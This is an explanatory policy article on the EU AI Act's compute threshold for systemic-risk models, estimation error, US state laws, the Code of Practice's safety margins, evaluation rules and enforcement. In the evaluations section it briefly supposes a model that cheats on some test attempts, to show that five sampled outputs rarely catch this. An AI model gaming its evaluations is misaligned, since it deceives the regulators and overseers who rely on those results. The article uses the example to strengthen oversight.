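Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The line was still $10^{25}$ in July 2026, according to the consolidated text in the European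 Commission's *Article 51*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two formulas for estimating compute:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U \qquad\text{or}\qquad C \approx 6\,P\,D.$$

In the first formula, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the training time in seconds, $H$ is each chip's peak speed, and $U$ is the average fraction of that speed the chips achieve. The second formula suits many large language models, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

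For an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second formula gives $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the provider used 5,000 chips for 60 days, at a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per chip and 35 percent utilization, the first formula gives $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, it gives $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the line.

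As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, even data they discard. If the invented model's provider generated 6 trillion tokens with a model of the same size and kept a tenth of them, that would add about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and push the total over the threshold. Providers do not have to count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments or training a larger model from which they distill a smaller one.

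### A permitted error of 30 percent

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties, and give the estimate to two significant figures in any notification. The Commission does not specify a confidence level for the 30 percent margin, so the last column below treats it as a 95 percent interval with a bell-shaped distribution.

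| Estimate ($10^{25}$ FLOP) | Range with 30% error | Response to the estimate | Probability of being above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.91 | Monitor | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 | Monitor | 23% |
| 1.1 | 0.77 to 1.43 | Notify | 72% |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | Notify | 98% |

The provider with an estimate of $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission on that figure alone, even though its uncertainty interval includes the line. It does have to monitor its compute closely in case the total reaches the line. This is the face-value rule, and the public bears the risk that an estimate just below the line has a true figure above it. An estimate of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ would be accurate enough even if the true figure were $1.28 \times 10^{25}$. The "best judgement" condition should stop a provider from deliberately choosing the method with the lowest result,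 but outsiders could rarely prove that it had done so.

The Commission also wants notice before training ends if the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. It doesn't specify whether a 23 percent chance is enough. The deadline is two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run, so some will have to notify before that run begins.

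The Commission uses a lower line of $10^{23}$ FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. One of its examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the Commission reports $10^{23}$ FLOP, exactly at the line. The unrounded result is $1.08 \times 10^{23}$, just above the line, and 40 percent utilization would give $8.6 \times 10^{22}$, below it. The Commission treats the line as indicative, so a model's actual range of abilities can override the number.

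Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This test compares two estimates. If the original took an estimated $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the modification $0.9 \times 10^{25}$, the ratio is 0.30. With an error of up to 30 percent in each figure, the true ratio could be between 0.16 and 0.56.

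If the company can't be expected to know or estimate a systemic-risk model's original compute, it compares the modification's compute with a third of $10^{25}$ instead. This fixed threshold removes one source of error but is much stricter here, because the modification uses almost three times that amount.

### Contesting the presumption

Once a model meets the threshold, its provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission requires the provider to produce the evidence. The provider's arguments rebut the presumption about the model's capabilities only if they "manifestly" call it into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

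The provider can submit benchmark results, including forecasts, to show that its model is behind the most advanced ones. Suppose the model scores 62% on 200 questions and a leading model scores 70%. Without paired results, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 17 percentage points, so the benchmark does not clearly show that the model is behind. The Commission doesn't say how large a gap it requires or with what confidence. It also expects the level that counts as most advanced to rise over time, so a model that is clearly behind today might not have been behind in an earlier year.

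The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This lets it include a distilled model that needed little compute of its own. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The position of the threshold may now be a larger problem than the 30 percent error, because more accurate estimates would not help if the threshold no longer separated the most advanced models from the rest. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year.

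### Compute, revenue and harm in US state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, set their compute thresholds ten times higher and apply their full duties only to developers that also exceed a revenue threshold.

| Law | Compute line | Annual revenue line | Allowance for estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | None | 30%, in the guidelines |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Above $500 million | None stated |
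| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Above $500 million | None stated |

California's definition counts the compute a developer has used or intends to use, including for later fine-tuning. Read literally, it would cover a developer that honestly estimated $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations but used $1.1 \times 10^{26}$. The definition states no allowance for error, though a court might consider the developer's good faith when setting a penalty. A cautious developer would therefore start complying before its estimate reaches the threshold.

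Companies can determine their revenue more precisely than their compute because they already keep accounts. But revenue doesn't measure the model, so a company with $450 million in revenue would fall below the line even if its model were more dangerous than a larger competitor's.

These laws define catastrophic risk by the scale of harm, which in California means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. No capability test measures such harm directly. Past incidents can't substitute for a direct measurement, because three years without an incident on that scale would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below about one a year, assuming it had stayed constant.

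California's law gives exact figures for deaths and damage, but it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk of that harm without specifying a probability. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess their capability thresholds, but the developer still has to decide which test results indicate a material risk.

### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice covers uncertainty in more detail. Providers can voluntarily use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

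Signatories must define risk tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They may release or continue developing a model only if they find the risks acceptable, so the burden of proof is on them.

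Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin in this decision. The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account uncertainty about three things:

- the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment
- the assessment itself, including weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the safeguards, which people may bypass or disable

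A guard band based on sampling error alone would therefore not be enough. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because it lets signatories base the margin on data. If better testing later raised the scores of five earlier models by 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 points, a margin equal to the average increase, 7.4 points, would have been too small for two of them.

The provider still chooses the size of the margin. Suppose two companies each set a line at a success rate of 0.40 and run 150 attempts, so each needs a guard band of 0.066 for sampling error. The first adds 0.02 for weak elicitation and 0.01 for later improvement, which puts its acceptance limit at 0.304. The second adds 0.10 and 0.05, which puts its limit at 0.184. A model with an estimate of 0.25 would pass at the first company and fail at the second, and both could claim to have considered every item on the list.

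The first company's margin might be inadequate, but the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these providers, would have to show why. Before release, it at least receives a report that justifies the decision, describes the margin in detail and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail.

The chapter specifies no confidence level. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high". It is hard to see how anyone could check the margin between "moderate" and an unacceptable level.

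The recital on precaution doesn't fill this gap. Signatories recognize that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment. The only stated consequence is that they should extrapolate current trends when identifying risks. This affects which risks they examine, but not whether an estimate counts as crossing a threshold when its uncertainty interval includes that threshold. Because signatories accept that the measures should be read in light of their purpose, a regulator could cite the recital to support a wide margin, but the recital doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

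### Requirements for evaluations

The chapter sets firmer requirements for testing. Signatories' evaluations must have internal validity (accurate results in the test setting), external validity (results that indicate behavior outside it) and reproducibility. The glossary's examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. Because these are only examples, a signatory could use other methods and report no interval.

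Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which should at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. This reduces the bias from weak elicitation, which a confidence interval doesn't include. The chapter gives at least 20 working days as a guide for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. If a signatory can't find qualified ones, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

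The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to detect occasional problems reliably. If a model cheated in 10 percent of attempts, five random samples would contain no cheating 59 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. With 29, the chance of missing the cheating would fall below 5 percent.

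### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can avoid some duties by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it then doesn't need independent outside evaluations and may not have to publish a summary of its report. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

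The provider must then show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The provider may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

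This resembles a non-inferiority test for dangerous capabilities, but the wording confuses the margin of error with the largest acceptable increase. A provider's estimate could have a negligible margin of error and still show a large increase, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical case, the reference model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly and the new model answers 305. Only the new model is right on 45 questions, and only the reference model is right on 40. The new model scores 1 percentage point higher, with a paired standard error of 1.8 points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.0 points.

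| Reading of the condition | Does the new model pass? |
|---|---|
| Its score may not be higher at all | No |
| Its score may not be significantly higher | Yes |
| The upper bound must be below 2 points | No |
| The upper bound must be below 5 points | Yes |

The second reading would favor providers that run small tests. The requirement for a wide safety margin counts against that reading, since it means that greater uncertainty should make the condition harder to meet. The last two readings fit the purpose best. As written, however, the condition isn't a non-inferiority test, because it doesn't set an acceptable increase or a confidence level. A provider could turn it into one by fixing both before testing. With a 2-point margin and the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing a model exactly as capable as the reference.

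The word "all" makes the condition stricter. If two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks, the new one would score no higher than the old one on all ten only about once in a thousand times, ignoring ties. If the new model had an 80 percent chance of passing a non-inferiority test on each benchmark, it would pass all ten only 11 percent of the time. The provider would need larger tests, but not a correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that is truly too capable on even one benchmark has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that benchmark's test, and so of passing them all.

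Two models could score equally on light-weight tests and still differ in a way that appears only with a large computing budget. The reference model could also be less safe than the provider thinks, especially if it qualified only because of its age. If it loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped.

### Enforcement since August 2026

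The Commission could not enforce the duties for these models until August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes its new powers, which include requesting information, testing a model itself, requiring safeguards and having a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail.

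The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes one set of requests as covering safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Providers' answers could show how they choose their margins. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation.

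The AI Office has also restricted marginal-risk clauses, which generally let a developer judge a model by the risk it adds to what other models already pose. Providers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, which describes the Office's August report on a meeting with signatories. The restriction is sensible, because a provider rarely knows a competitor's model well enough to estimate the added risk, and a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

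*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office still bases its enforcement on definitions that providers partly set themselves. It proposes a public taxonomy that would show choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without dictating them. If the taxonomy covered safety margins, outsiders could see, for example, that one company allows 2 points for weak elicitation and another allows 10. The taxonomy would not make the first company change its margin, so the AI Office would still have to judge whether 2 points was enough.

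Regulators need people who can repeat the tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that may need designation even though its compute is below the line.
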